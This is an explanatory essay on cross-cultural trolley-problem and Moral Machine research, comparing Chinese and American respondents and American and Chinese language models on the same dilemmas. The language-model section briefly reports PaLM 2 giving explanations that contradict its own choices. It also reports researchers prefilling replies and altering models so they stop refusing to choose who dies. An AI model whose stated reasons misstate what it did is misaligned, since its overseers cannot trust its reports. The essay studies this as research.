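Even if Chinese visitors opened the description less often than Americans, this is unlikely to be the main reason for China's low figures on age and number. Opening it less often would make all their preferences look weaker, including the preference for sparing people who cross legally, which is strong in China's results.

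The country clusters largely persisted among visitors who hadn't opened the written description, and the few changes mostly involved countries with French ties, so a poor Chinese translation can't explain why China belongs to the Eastern cluster. The trolley cases can't be checked this way because their pictures always came with text. Awad and colleagues checked the translations by having them translated back, but that process can miss differences in tone.

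Phone use is another possible source of differences between countries. On a phone, visitors could see only one of the two outcomes at a time, and the characters were smaller. The preferences of phone and desktop users differed somewhat but were always in the same direction.

### Which findings are most exposed

The ranking of Switch, Loop and Footbridge is the most reliable finding. The same people judged all three cases, so a skewed sample could produce a false ranking only if people who did not visit the site would rank the cases differently.

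Sampling problems are fairly unlikely to change the direction of the gap between China and the United States on sacrifice, but the size of the gap depends on the question's wording. Responses may show no gap when people are asked whether the act is wrong, even where they show a large one when people are asked what someone should do.

The age gap between the two countries is the result most vulnerable to sampling bias, because it is estimated at only 5 to 11 points. If the bias in the two samples differed by a few points, that could account for much of a 5-point gap. The preference for the young within each country is more vulnerable to the effects of the forced choice. People usually save the child when they must choose by age or by something else in the scene, but many of them might prefer a car that doesn't take age into account.

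## Whether dilemma answers predict conduct or wider moral outlook

When Chinese and British students made a trolley-style choice with real consequences, the Chinese students were again less willing to harm one person to spare five. A group's average answers to hypothetical dilemmas may therefore be some guide to its conduct, even though one person's answers only weakly predict that person's behaviour. The lower Chinese rate of endorsing sacrifice doesn't by itself show less concern for other people's welfare, because someone can refuse to kill one person to save five and still care a great deal about the five.

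### British and Chinese choices about real meals

For the first experiment in *Cultural differences in responses to real-life and hypothetical trolley problems*, Gold, Colman and Pulford replaced deaths with lost meals. They recruited 45 British and 61 Chinese participants through the University of Leicester, along with about 60 people from other countries who weren't native English speakers. Everyone read a brochure about a Ugandan orphanage, with photos and short biographies of the children. The researchers had set aside 30p for each child, enough for one meal.

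Participants then watched a ball roll across a screen towards the photos of five children, who would lose their meals if it hit them. They had 11 seconds to click a switch that would send the ball towards a sixth child instead. The researchers actually deducted the lost meals from their donation, and participants knew they would.

The separate group of British and Chinese participants who answered the train case described earlier also gave hypothetical answers to the orphan case and to a case about a game show whose contestants could each lose £100. The participants had no time limit.

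| Would act, or did act, to spare the five | British | Chinese | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orphans' meals, real | 80% | 49% | 31 points |
| Orphans' meals, hypothetical | 91% | 73% | 18 points |
| Train, hypothetical | 76% | 64% | 12 points |
| Game show, hypothetical | 64% | 33% | 30 points |

The 95% interval for the gap runs from about 14 to 48 percentage points, so the gap is clear but its size is uncertain. In the comparison group from other countries, 69% clicked, significantly more than among the Chinese participants, so studying abroad in a second language can't be the whole explanation. Slower decisions are another possible explanation, because the researchers counted anyone who ran out of time as refusing. Participants who clicked usually did so after about six seconds, and the Chinese participants among them were not significantly slower, but nobody knows how many of those who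 didn't click were still deciding.

Fewer people acted than the hypothetical answers suggested, by 24 percentage points among the Chinese and 11 among the British. The samples were small, so the difference between these two drops could be due to chance. The hypothetical answers did correctly predict which nationality would act more often.

The gap was also wider for £100 than for lives. That counts slightly against the idea that the Chinese participants put less value on saving lives, since we might then expect the widest gap in the train case. But only 100 people answered these questions, so this difference could be chance too.

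Gold and colleagues suggest fatalism as an explanation, citing a traditional Chinese belief in fate and *wu-wei*, the Taoist ideal of letting events take their natural course. On a 1-to-7 scale, their Chinese participants agreed more than the British ones that it is usually best not to interfere with the natural course of events (4.49 against 3.37) and reported a stronger belief in fate (4.66 against 3.72). People who scored higher on these questions were less likely to say they would act (correlation −0.32).

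This correlation is weaker support than it looks. Participants answered the questions after the dilemmas, and agreeing that it's best not to interfere is close to repeating a refusal to pull the lever. The correlation also combines the two nationalities, so it partly reflects the Chinese participants' higher scores on fate and lower scores on action. On a standard questionnaire about how much control people feel they have over their lives, the two groups scored almost the same.

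The reasons people wrote down are more varied. Five of the 16 Chinese participants who wouldn't divert the train mentioned destiny, fate or nature. In the orphan case, only one of 12 mentioned destiny, while four said they had no right to make the decision. Gold and colleagues offer this as a second explanation, and it fits the idea that some Chinese respondents hold back because acting isn't their role. British participants who wouldn't divert the train most often gave a similar reason, that they didn't want the responsibility. Participants of both nationalities who would act gave much the same reason as each other, that it served the greater good.

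### Shocking mice

In *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?* (2019), Bostyn and Roets defend an experiment in which the victims were in the same room as the participants. They point out that the orphans in the Leicester experiment, by contrast, lived on another continent and ended up with more meals whatever participants clicked.

For that experiment, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, first had students at Ghent University rate how appropriate sacrifice would be in ten hypothetical dilemmas. One or two weeks later, 192 of the students came to a laboratory one at a time. They saw an electroshock machine connected to two cages, one holding five mice and the other a single mouse. An experimenter told them that the five mice would receive a very painful but nonlethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to redirect it to the single mouse. The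 machine never delivered a shock, but the students learned this only afterwards. Another 83 students only read about the situation and said what they would do.

84% of the students facing live mice pressed the button, compared with 66% of those who imagined the situation. In Leicester, people had been less willing to act when the stakes were real. So no standard correction turns a survey percentage into a forecast of behaviour.

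The students' ratings of the ten dilemmas predicted what they said they would do to imaginary mice. Whether the ratings also predicted what students did to real mice is the disputed question. Bostyn and colleagues measured the link with an odds ratio, where the odds of an event with probability *p* are

odds = p / (1 − p)

Each step up in a student's average rating multiplied the odds of pressing the button by 2.14 for imaginary mice and by 1.35 for real ones. With real mice, a student with an 84% chance of pressing would go up to about 88%. That would be a weak effect, and the result for real mice wasn't statistically significant. Bostyn and colleagues concluded that hypothetical dilemmas have little value for predicting behaviour.

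But the estimate is imprecise. The published test statistic implies a 95% interval for the real-mouse odds ratio of about 0.7 to 2.7, which includes both 1 (no link) and 2.14 (a link as strong as the one for imaginary mice). In a commentary, Evans and Brandt tested directly whether the link was weaker for real mice than for imaginary ones and found no significant difference. Bostyn and Roets concede that the study was too small for that test.

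Students who approved more of hypothetical sacrifice did feel less discomfort and doubt about the real decision and, if they pressed the button, did so faster. A hypothetical answer may therefore reflect how hard someone finds a choice more than what they will choose.

In *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019) say hypothetical judgements probably have some predictive power. They also worry that the deception made students suspicious. The average answer was 55 on a scale from 0 (certain the shocks were real) to 100 (certain they weren't), and many students were evidently unsure. Most were still very uncomfortable, and leaving out the most sceptical students didn't change the results.

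### Plunkett and Greene's reply

Plunkett and Greene (2019) object to how Bostyn and colleagues analysed the students' ratings of sacrifice and refusal. Bostyn and colleagues entered the two ratings as separate predictors. Plunkett and Greene instead subtracted one from the other, because someone deciding whether to press a button has to compare the options. The difference predicted behaviour a little better, with an odds ratio of 1.56 (p = 0.077). Their Bayes factor, which measures how strongly data support one hypothesis over another, favoured neither a link nor the absence of one. Bostyn and Roets reply that subtracting discards information and assumes that both ratings matter equally. I don't think the choice of method matters much, because neither analysis can establish or rule out a modest link.

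Plunkett and Greene also make a broader objection, which matters more for comparing countries. They argue that trolley dilemmas were never meant to be personality tests or stand-ins for emergencies. The dilemmas are useful because of the contrast between cases. For example, the same person will flip a switch but won't push someone. Plunkett and Greene compare the dilemmas to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. The illusion shows something about how vision works, and it would be silly to complain that it doesn't measure how well someone sees.

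If that's right, it justifies research on the ranking of Switch, Loop and Footbridge, but not the comparison of levels between China and the United States, which uses the dilemmas to measure how groups of people differ. Plunkett and Greene allow this use, especially with methods that separate the processes behind an answer, but they don't think it is the best use of the dilemmas.

The ranking may not predict conduct. Gold, Pulford and Colman (2015), in *Do as I say, don't do as I do*, found that differences in people's moral judgements of trolley problems did not translate into differences in their decisions when the consequences were real. People everywhere could agree that one way of causing a harm is worse than another and still act much the same in both cases.

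### Later experiments with real stakes

Bostyn and other researchers have since repeated the shock experiment with human victims. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, 794 participants across two studies decided whether to let two people receive painful shocks or redirect the electricity to a third. The recipients were working with the researchers, but the shocks were real. This time, hypothetical answers "moderately" predicted what participants did. In *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest", which is probably the safer description.

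Participants in these studies made the choice twice, the second time after watching the first round of shocks. About a third switched, mostly to spread the pain more evenly. According to Bostyn, a person's first decision did not help predict their second. A questionnaire completed two weeks earlier is therefore unlikely to predict a real choice much better.

Some participants explained their choices in terms that Gold and colleagues had linked to Chinese culture. One said that fate had decided who was sitting where and that they didn't want to be responsible for choosing the victim. Others thought two people in pain would at least have each other. The studies weren't about China, so the appeal to fate makes it harder to treat fatalism as distinctively Chinese, although it could still be more common there.

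*Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (2026) describes a version of the trolley dilemma with money, in which participants' choices decided which other participants lost their payoffs. Those making the choices had answered hypothetical trolley dilemmas four to five years earlier, and their earlier answers were statistically significant predictors of the new choices, though this doesn't mean the link was strong. Still, a link lasting that long is surprising, and it suggests that hypothetical answers partly reflect something stable about a person.

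Even if dilemma answers only weakly predict an individual's conduct, they could predict differences between countries better. One person's answer depends partly on mood, chance and how they picture the scene, and these influences mostly cancel out in an average over thousands of people. But averaging doesn't remove an influence that pushes a whole country in one direction. If real stakes discourage Chinese participants more than Western ones from intervening, as the orphan experiment weakly suggests, the surveys would understate the gap in conduct. That experiment is the only direct evidence on this, and it used students in Britain and had no American participants.

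### Instrumental harm and impartial beneficence

The philosopher Guy Kahane and colleagues at Oxford argue that trolley dilemmas miss the more important half of utilitarianism. Quillette's *Utilitarianism's Missing Dimensions* (2018) explains both halves. *Instrumental harm* is the willingness to sacrifice innocent people when the greater good requires it. *Impartial beneficence* is equal concern for everyone's wellbeing, near or far, which implies that people who have more than they need should give some of it to those who have too little. The group developed a questionnaire, the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, that scores the two separately.

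A consistent utilitarian accepts both impartial concern for strangers and harming some people for a greater good, but many people accept only one. Someone might give a fifth of their income to strangers overseas and be horrified at the thought of pushing a man off a bridge to save others. A general who would sacrifice a village to win a war might care very little about anyone outside his own country.

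Trolley dilemmas can't show how respondents differ in impartial beneficence. All six potential victims are strangers, so the answer doesn't show whether a respondent would value a stranger's life as much as a cousin's. The respondent also gives up nothing by saving the five, so the answer doesn't show what they would sacrifice to help anyone.

The ratings from the mouse experiment are consistent with this. Approval of sacrifice was slightly higher among students who scored higher on psychopathy (a correlation of 0.24) and slightly lower among those with more concern for other people's feelings (−0.14). If endorsing sacrifice mainly expressed concern for others, we'd expect the opposite. But both correlations are small, and neither trait predicted what students did to the real mice. Bostyn and colleagues infer from this that most of the students who pressed the button were trying to reduce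 harm. That seems plausible for mice, since 84% of the students pressed it and they can't all have been callous.

Stated utilitarian views may not predict conduct well either. Jawa Pos' *Pilih Kepentingan Banyak Orang atau Hak Individu*, an Indonesian newspaper's summary of a *Psychology Today* article, describes an experiment with 321 American adults. They could take a dollar from one person so that five others would receive a dollar each, and about 69% did. Their scores on a questionnaire about utilitarianism didn't predict who would. This is weak evidence because it's a second-hand account of a single experiment with very small sums.

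### Process dissociation

In 2018, Paul Conway and colleagues, including Greene, replied to Kahane's group that sacrificial judgements do reflect concern for the greater good. They based this on *process dissociation*, which separates concern for the outcome from a lack of concern about causing harm.

The method compares ordinary sacrificial dilemmas with cases where the same harm does more damage than good. In the hospital story used earlier to explain the CNI model, these are the version where the fatal medicine stops a deadly virus and the version where it only prevents stomach cramps. The model assumes that, with probability *U*, an answer follows the outcomes. Otherwise, with probability *D*, it rejects the harm, and if neither applies it accepts the harm. That gives two equations:

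P(reject | harm does more good) = (1 − U) × D

P(reject | harm does less good) = U + (1 − U) × D

Subtracting the first from the second leaves *U*, and dividing the first by (1 − *U*) gives *D*. Three invented countries show why this matters:

| | Accept harm that does more good | Accept harm that does less good | U | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 58% | 18% | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Country B | 80% | 40% | 0.40 | 0.33 |
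| Country C | 80% | 10% | 0.70 | 0.67 |

People in A pay as much attention to outcomes as people in B, but they are more averse to causing harm. Only people in C are more concerned with outcomes than people in A. The first column alone makes A look less utilitarian than both B and C.

The method can also explain how endorsing sacrifice could go with psychopathy in some people and with good intentions in others, because a low *D* and a high *U* both raise the acceptance rate. According to Plunkett and Greene, Conway and colleagues showed that in healthy people, utilitarian judgements also reflect a motivation to help others. Greene is an author of both papers, so this isn't an independent endorsement.

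The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Kahane's group can accept that some people endorse sacrifice because they want to save lives. Conway argues in the *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* that dilemmas don't show whether ordinary people are utilitarians or deontologists, though they can help psychologists study how people reach moral judgements. A high *U* shows only that someone responds to the numbers in a story, not that they would give money to strangers or treat foreigners and neighbours alike. Process dissociation alone therefore can't measure impartial beneficence.

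The closest evidence for China is the CNI comparison, whose *C* parameter plays a similar role to *U*. Chinese and American participants didn't reliably differ on *C*. This is far from conclusive, but it doesn't support the idea that Chinese respondents care less about how many people live.

### Caring about the many in other ways

People can also reject the option with the least total harm because they care how the harm is distributed. Naked Science's *Ради спасения одного от боли студенты пожертвовали группой*, a Russian news report on a study in *PNAS Nexus*, describes 52 South Korean students who decided how long virtual people would keep a hand in ice water. They could give one person a long exposure or split a larger total among three or four. On average, they added 68 seconds to the group's total to spare the one person an especially large share.

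Participants did this even when they had to press a button to change the default, so they weren't just avoiding action. The study shows that refusing to minimise total harm can come from concern about suffering, but it had no Western comparison group and nobody actually suffered. This kind of fairness also can't easily explain answers to Switch, where anyone who is hit dies and there is no option to cause five small harms instead.

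Equality can play the same role in trolley cases. Some Chinese participants told Gold and colleagues that all lives are equal. This reason is impartial because it gives every person the same standing, but it isn't utilitarian, since utilitarians would count five equal lives as five times as important as one. In a survey, such an answer counts against sacrifice, but it isn't evidence that the respondent lacks concern for strangers.

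### Data that would show less concern for the many

The most useful evidence of a difference in concern for numbers would come from choices where helping more people doesn't require harming anyone. If Chinese respondents to Foot's drug case chose the five patients over the one less often than Americans did, that would be much better evidence than any answer to the footbridge case. The Moral Machine's scenes that compare larger and smaller groups provide some of this evidence, but the gap between the two countries was small and may partly reflect other details of the scenes.

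Researchers could measure impartial beneficence by giving the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale to random samples in both countries. They would first need to check that people with the same degree of concern get the same score whether they answer in Chinese or English. The East Asian habit of choosing the midpoint of a scale could otherwise distort the comparison. Because questionnaire scores may not predict behaviour, researchers should also have the same respondents divide real money between themselves, people nearby and strangers far away.

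Having those people also answer Switch and Footbridge would connect the results to the existing surveys. If the Chinese respondents scored lower than the Americans on instrumental harm but about the same on impartial beneficence, the drug case and the money, the trolley gap would reflect disagreement about what one may do to one person rather than how much the other five matter. Lower Chinese scores on all four measures would be evidence of less concern for the many.

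## How American and Chinese language models answer the same dilemmas

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can answer Moral Machine dilemmas described in words. There is no good evidence that Chinese models answer like the Chinese public or American models like the American public. Two models from the same country, or even the same company, often differ by more than the two publics do. Asking in Chinese rather than English changes many of a model's answers but doesn't reliably bring them closer to those of Chinese respondents.

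### Measuring a model's distance from a country

In *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2023) turned the website's pictures into paragraphs of text. In one example, a self-driving car with failed brakes can continue and kill three elderly people who are crossing on red, or swerve into a barrier and kill the man, woman and boy inside. The model must answer "Case 1" or "Case 2". After 10,000 to 50,000 such scenes, Takemoto computed the model's AMCE for each of the nine attributes, as Awad and colleagues had done for people. The distance between a model and a population is the straight-line distance between their two sets of nine AMCEs, like the earlier distance between countries but without the standardising.

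Age and number are enough to show how this works. The midpoints of the earlier estimates give China AMCEs of 0.38 for age and 0.43 for number, and the United States 0.54 and 0.55. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about 0.2 and 0.7 in a later test, so its distances are:

- to the United States, √[(0.20 − 0.54)² + (0.70 − 0.55)²] = 0.37
- to China, √[(0.20 − 0.38)² + (0.70 − 0.43)²] = 0.32

The two countries are only 0.20 apart, and GPT-4o is further than that from either public. Overall, it is slightly closer to China, but the national figures are too rough for that to mean much. GPT-4o gives age little weight, which brings it nearer to China, but it is nearer to the United States on number.

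A program that chose at random would have AMCEs of zero. Its distance would be 0.57 from China and 0.77 from the United States, because Chinese preferences on these two attributes are weaker. A model can therefore score closer to China than to the United States simply because its answers are nearly random.

A model's results can also differ greatly from a population's even if it always gives the majority's answer. A model that spared the larger group every time would have an AMCE of 1, far above either country's figure. The human figures are lower because people disagree with one another and sometimes answer inconsistently, and a model that answers the same way each time can't reproduce that variation.

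### American models against human respondents

Takemoto's first study covered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI, PaLM 2 from Google and Llama 2 from Meta. The two OpenAI models were closest to the worldwide human average. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) extended the test to 52 models, none from a Chinese developer. The distance from the human average was 0.6 to 0.8 for GPT-4, 0.9 to 1.0 for GPT-4o, and 1.2 for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Judging by the human AMCEs in the article, random answers would be about 1.1 from that average.

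These distances hide large disagreements between models. People worldwide spare pedestrians over passengers in about 55% of scenes. GPT-4o did so in more than 75%, and Claude 3 Opus in about 30%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash rose from about 15% in one version to about 85% in the next. That change of about 70 points is far larger than the estimated 5-to-11-point gap between Chinese and American respondents on age.

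For *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024), Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues wrote 460 scenes, translated them into 107 languages and tested 19 models on them. The Llama figures below are averages across all 107 languages, while the GPT-4o figures come from bin Ahmad and Takemoto's English test.

| | Spares the younger | Spares the larger group |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese respondents (estimate) | 66–72% | 70–73% |
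| American respondents (estimate) | 74–80% | 76–79% |
| GPT-4o | about 60% | about 85% |
| Llama 3 70B | 77% | 83% |
| Llama 3 8B | 52% | 74% |

The scenes in the two tests weren't identical, so small differences mean little. But the models don't share an American pattern. Llama 3 70B is close to American respondents on age, while Llama 3 8B, a smaller model that Meta released alongside it, scores 25 points lower, which puts it below the Chinese range. GPT-4o spares the young less often than either American or Chinese respondents do, and it spares the larger group more often.

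### Chinese models beside American ones

Jin and colleagues included two sizes of Qwen 2, from the Chinese company Alibaba. They measured distance over six attributes, using shares of choices instead of AMCEs, so their figures aren't comparable with Takemoto's.

| Model | Developer's country | Distance from human answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | United States | 0.55 |
| Qwen 2 7B | China | 0.77 |
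| GPT-4 | United States | 0.81 |
| Qwen 2 72B | China | 1.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | United States | 1.45 |

The Chinese models fall in the middle of the American ones. This doesn't show how far they are from each other, because two models can be equally far from people in opposite directions. All we can get from their distances to humans, *d*₁ and *d*₂, is a range:

|*d*₁ − *d*₂| ≤ distance between the models ≤ *d*₁ + *d*₂

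GPT-4 and Qwen 2 72B could be anywhere from 0.39 to 2.01 apart, so we can't say whether they differ more from each other than from people. But Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o mini, both American, must be at least 0.90 apart. On this scale, the Chinese and American publics are only about 0.10 apart on age and number, though the other four attributes would add to that distance.

The broadest test that includes both countries' models is by Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*. It covers 75 model configurations, including several from DeepSeek and Qwen. Larger models were closer to the worldwide human average, and the fitted trend was

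distance ∝ size^(−0.10)

where size is the number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. A model ten times larger is about 21% closer. In the simplest version of the fit, a model with 1 billion parameters has a distance of about 1.4, one with 10 billion about 1.1, and one with 1,000 billion about 0.7. A typical 10-billion-parameter model is thus no closer to people than random answers would be.

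Larger models generally came closer to the average person's preferences in the Chinese families, DeepSeek and Qwen, as they did in Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. After adjusting for size, a typical family's distance from those preferences differs from the average by less than 10%, while individual models vary around the trend by about 23%. A model's developer is therefore a weak predictor of how far it is from the average person. The comparison uses one worldwide average, mostly of Western respondents, so it can't show whether DeepSeek is closer to Chinese respondents than Llama is. Takemoto has published every model's nine AMCEs, and Awad and colleagues released the national data, so anyone could calculate this.

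*A Cross-Cultural Comparison of LLM-based Public Opinion Simulation* (2025) tested how well DeepSeek-V3, Qwen 2.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 could predict people's answers to American and Chinese opinion surveys. On the Chinese survey, where Chinese models should have done better if they had absorbed Chinese opinion especially well, DeepSeek led by only 0.01 in accuracy, on foreign aid and individualism. Its clearest lead was on an American question about abortion, where it scored 0.53 and the next-best model scored 0.46.

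OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek have since replaced all the models named so far. The models in *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025), which put 27 trolley cases to OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen models, among others, have also been replaced. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 between January and April 2026, and both developers have released newer models since. That study also had to turn off reasoning, the step-by-step working that many models now do before they answer, because its method requires the probability of each possible next word. This could affect its results, since Takemoto found that reasoning brought models, especially small ones, closer to human answers.

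### Asking in Chinese and in English

Vida and colleagues gave models 6,500 scenes in the ten languages of the Moral Machine website, using the site's own translations. The answers changed with the language, but the languages did not group together in any model the way countries had in the human results. For example, Gemini 1.0 Pro gave less weight to youth when answering in Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Korean than in the other languages. This matches the direction of the human results, although the estimate was imprecise. But in those four languages it also gave less weight to crossing legally, whereas Chinese respondents rank 9th in the world for the weight they give it.

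Jin and colleagues found that every model's answers varied across languages, and that Qwen 2 72B's varied rather more than GPT-4's. Llama 3.1 70B was closer to human answers in Chinese (0.38) than in English (0.58), so American models don't necessarily match human answers best in English. When the researchers sorted the 107 languages into four groups by Llama's answers, Chinese and English were in the same group.

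Ng and Kasneci tested national differences more directly by asking four models which person or group a robot should help first, in English for the United States, Chinese for China, Japanese for Japan and Spanish for Mexico. For each pair of countries, they checked whether the model favoured the larger, younger or higher-status side more often for the country whose Moral Machine respondents did so more often. Their score, Kendall's τ, is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs, including ties. A score of 1 would be a perfect match.

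The overall score was 0.09. GPT-4o scored 0.01 and DeepSeek R1 −0.05, so the Chinese model did no better than the American one. One reason for the low scores is that models often gave the same answer regardless of country when choosing between a larger and a smaller group. In those dilemmas, 83% of GPT-4o's results and 60% of DeepSeek's showed no difference between countries. Only prompts that described each country's tendencies consistently improved the match, and those prompts nearly give the model the answer.

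The setting could affect the models' answers more than the language does. In Chinese, the models strongly favoured a child over a grandparent in 14 of 16 results when both needed a companion robot's comfort. They leaned towards the older person in 13 of 16 when a jobless young adult and an older adult with chronic needs both wanted the last appointment for welfare support. Either scenario alone would give a misleading picture of how the models treat age in Chinese.

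Studies of everyday moral questions have had similar results. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) tested 13 models in six languages and found that they generally matched human judgements best in English, even when the judgements came from Chinese speakers. If prompting in Chinese brought out Chinese values, the models should have matched those speakers best in Chinese.

Developers may still make a difference when the conversation is in Chinese. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) gave models posts from an online forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Averaging its figures by the developer's country gives:

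| Share of posters the model found at fault | All in English | All in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Five Chinese models | 40% | 28% |
| Seven American models | 38% | 37% |

Four Chinese models, DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Baidu's Ernie, found fault less often in Chinese, by 12 to 24 percentage points, but GLM, also Chinese, found fault more often. No American model's rate changed by more than 10 points. With so few models, this could be chance, and rates vary widely within each country. In Chinese, the American models' rates ranged from 22% to 61%.

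*Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) also found a bigger difference between Chinese and American models in Mandarin than in English. In Mandarin, DeepSeek judged questionable behaviour towards institutions more strictly than four American models did, with an average acceptability rating of 2.36 against 2.84. In English, the ratings were 2.71 and 2.94. But DeepSeek was more permissive than the American models on personal dilemmas in Mandarin. The study suggests that content moderation in DeepSeek's Mandarin training is a likelier cause than a generally stricter Chinese morality, which wouldn't produce that pattern.

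### Trading lives in one country for lives in another

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure how much models value the lives of people from different countries. They repeatedly made models choose between two outcomes and calculated a utility for each outcome from the choices. From these utilities they worked out exchange rates, such as how many American lives a model treats as equal to one Japanese life. They reported that GPT-4o valued lives in the United States below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. Favouritism towards the developer's own country would have put American lives first.

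The method assumes that an outcome's utility varies randomly around an average, μ. In a simple version, the probability of choosing A over B is

P(A over B) = Φ(μ_A − μ_B)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose a model saves ten people in China over ten in the United States in 60% of forced choices. The gap in utility is then 0.25. Suppose it also saves 100 people over 10 in 84% of choices, so that ten times as many lives adds 1.0. If utility keeps rising by the same amount with each tenfold increase, the model is indifferent when the American group is 10^0.25, or about 1.8, times as large. A 60–40 lean has become a rate of 1.8 American lives to one Chinese life, which sounds like a much firmer view than the answers support.

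A more basic objection comes from *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), which found that GPT-4o valued lives in different countries equally on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint. It ranked the countries only when the midpoint was removed. Similarly, Bigman and Gray found that most people chose equal treatment when they could. The forced answers may still show a real preference, but GPT-4o doesn't express it when it can choose neutrality.

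The closest thing to a replication is *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), which argues that a model's preferences depend on its deployment context. The study cut the original 510 outcomes to 50, which make 1,225 pairs. Each model judged every pair ten times in each order in each of five contexts, giving 122,500 answers per model. If the exchange rates change with context, a rate measured in one context isn't a fixed property of the model.

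Prompt wording can also create apparent national favouritism. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026) asked models to put a price on an hour's delay in different countries. With one prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same answer, $25, for most countries, which made 98% of African countries look overvalued relative to national income.

### Refusals and wording

Many models refuse to choose who should die. In Takemoto's study, the smallest version of Llama 2 gave a usable answer in about 80% of scenes, but the next size up gave almost none. Vida and colleagues got no usable answers from any version of Llama 2 in any language. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), models also frequently refused to answer Moral Machine dilemmas in the first trials.

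Jin and colleagues reduced refusals by starting the model's reply with an unfinished sentence about whom the car should save if it has to decide, which the model then completed. They also altered four models to refuse less, and the altered versions gave answers closer to those of humans. How researchers handle refusals can therefore change the result, and could distort a comparison between countries if Chinese and American models refuse on different topics. In the opinion-survey study, the researchers left DeepSeek R1 out of most of the analysis because so many of its answers were invalid.

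GPT-3.5 usually spared the larger group in Takemoto's test but the smaller group in Vida and colleagues' test. Takemoto asked the model which case was "better for autonomous driving", while Vida and colleagues told it that it was a self-driving car and had to type "1" or "2". They suspect that this difference in instructions explains the opposite results.

Llama 3 70B also favoured pets over humans and smaller groups over larger ones in their test, but it spared humans 94% of the time in Jin and colleagues' test. In the first test, the model may have treated "1" and "2" as the group to save, when each number stood for the scenario in which that group dies. That would reverse every preference, and it seems a likelier explanation than a real preference for pets over humans.

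Smaller changes in wording matter less. Jin and colleagues tried five paraphrases of their opening sentence on two Llama models, and at least four of the five produced the same answer in 76% of cases. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* reports that telling a model to answer as a particular kind of person can also shift its choices.

### Answers and actions

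All of these tests record a model's answers, which may not predict what it does with tools. Developers increasingly connect models to tools that let them send messages, run programs or control equipment. In a survey, the prompt names two groups, and the model chooses which should live. A model that schedules ambulances would first have to detect such a choice from calls and maps, and it would also have other instructions to follow, such as keeping response times down.

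A model's stated reason may contradict its choice, even within a single answer. PaLM 2 sometimes chose to save the smaller group, and when Takemoto asked why, the explanation it generated was often that fewer people would die. We therefore shouldn't assume that a model's stated principles will guide a long series of actions.

Ng and Kasneci's robot scenarios are closer to real use, though the models still only chose between two options. GPT-4o almost always helped a homeless patient before a chief executive in a rehabilitation session, but often put a celebrity before an ordinary traveller when rebooking tickets. A better test would give Chinese and American models control of the same simulated dispatch system and vary the number and age of the people in each emergency. Researchers could compute AMCEs from each model's dispatch decisions and compare them with its answers to written dilemmas.

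### How a model can differ from its country's public

Developers first train a language model to predict text. That text is a poor sample of public opinion, because novelists, translators and people who write a lot online contribute far more of it than people who write little. *Do large language models rank moral values?* describes DeepSeek's training data as mostly Chinese and English, so an American and a Chinese model can learn from many of the same documents. Takemoto suggests that heavy use of Western text may explain why models favour larger groups so strongly, since that preference tends to be stronger in more individualist countries.

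Developers then train the model to behave as they want, often using ratings of its answers and written rules. This can produce choices that don't match the public's in any country. Respondents in every country the Moral Machine compared seem to spare fit people over less fit ones, and executives over homeless people. Claude 3 Opus did the reverse on both, with AMCEs of about −0.5 and −0.3, so it can't have copied those preferences from American or Chinese respondents. bin Ahmad and Takemoto think such models may be over-applying a principle of protecting vulnerable people.

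A developer's written specification could have the same effect. Suppose an American company trains its model to ignore age when lives are at stake, and the training succeeds completely. The model's AMCE for age would be zero, closer to the Chinese figure of about 0.38 than to the American 0.54. A researcher might conclude that the model had Chinese values, even though about 80% of the Americans and Britons whom Bigman and Gray surveyed wanted cars to ignore age too.

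## From national survey averages to rules for machines

To make a machine reflect public opinion, a developer could build people's survey answers into it directly, and researchers have made a prototype that does this with Moral Machine data. If China and the United States each built such a system from the answers of the website's visitors in that country, the two cars would probably make the same choice when the people at risk differed only in age or only in number. Governments haven't written their rules for driverless cars this way, and Germany's rules contradict what most German visitors chose. Choices about crashes are weak evidence about whether the future would be better with China or the United States leading in AI.

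### Turning answers into votes

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, proposed that a model of each person's preferences should vote on what the car does. Their team included members of the Moral Machine project, and they used about 18.3 million answers from 1.3 million visitors. The procedure has four steps:

1. People compare pairs of outcomes, as they do on the Moral Machine website.
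2. Software learns a model of each person's preferences from those comparisons.
3. It combines the individual models into one summary model.
4. In an emergency, the car uses the summary model to pick an outcome.

For the second step, the software describes each group with 23 numbers, such as how many girls or elderly men it contains and whether its members are crossing legally. It then gives the voter a weight for each number. A group's score is the sum of its numbers multiplied by the voter's weights, and the probability that the voter spares group A over group B is

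P(A over B) = Φ(score of A − score of B)

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. If a voter's weights give a girl a score of 0.5 and an elderly man 0.2, the model predicts that this voter would spare the girl 62% of the time. The software chooses the weights that make the voter's actual answers most likely.

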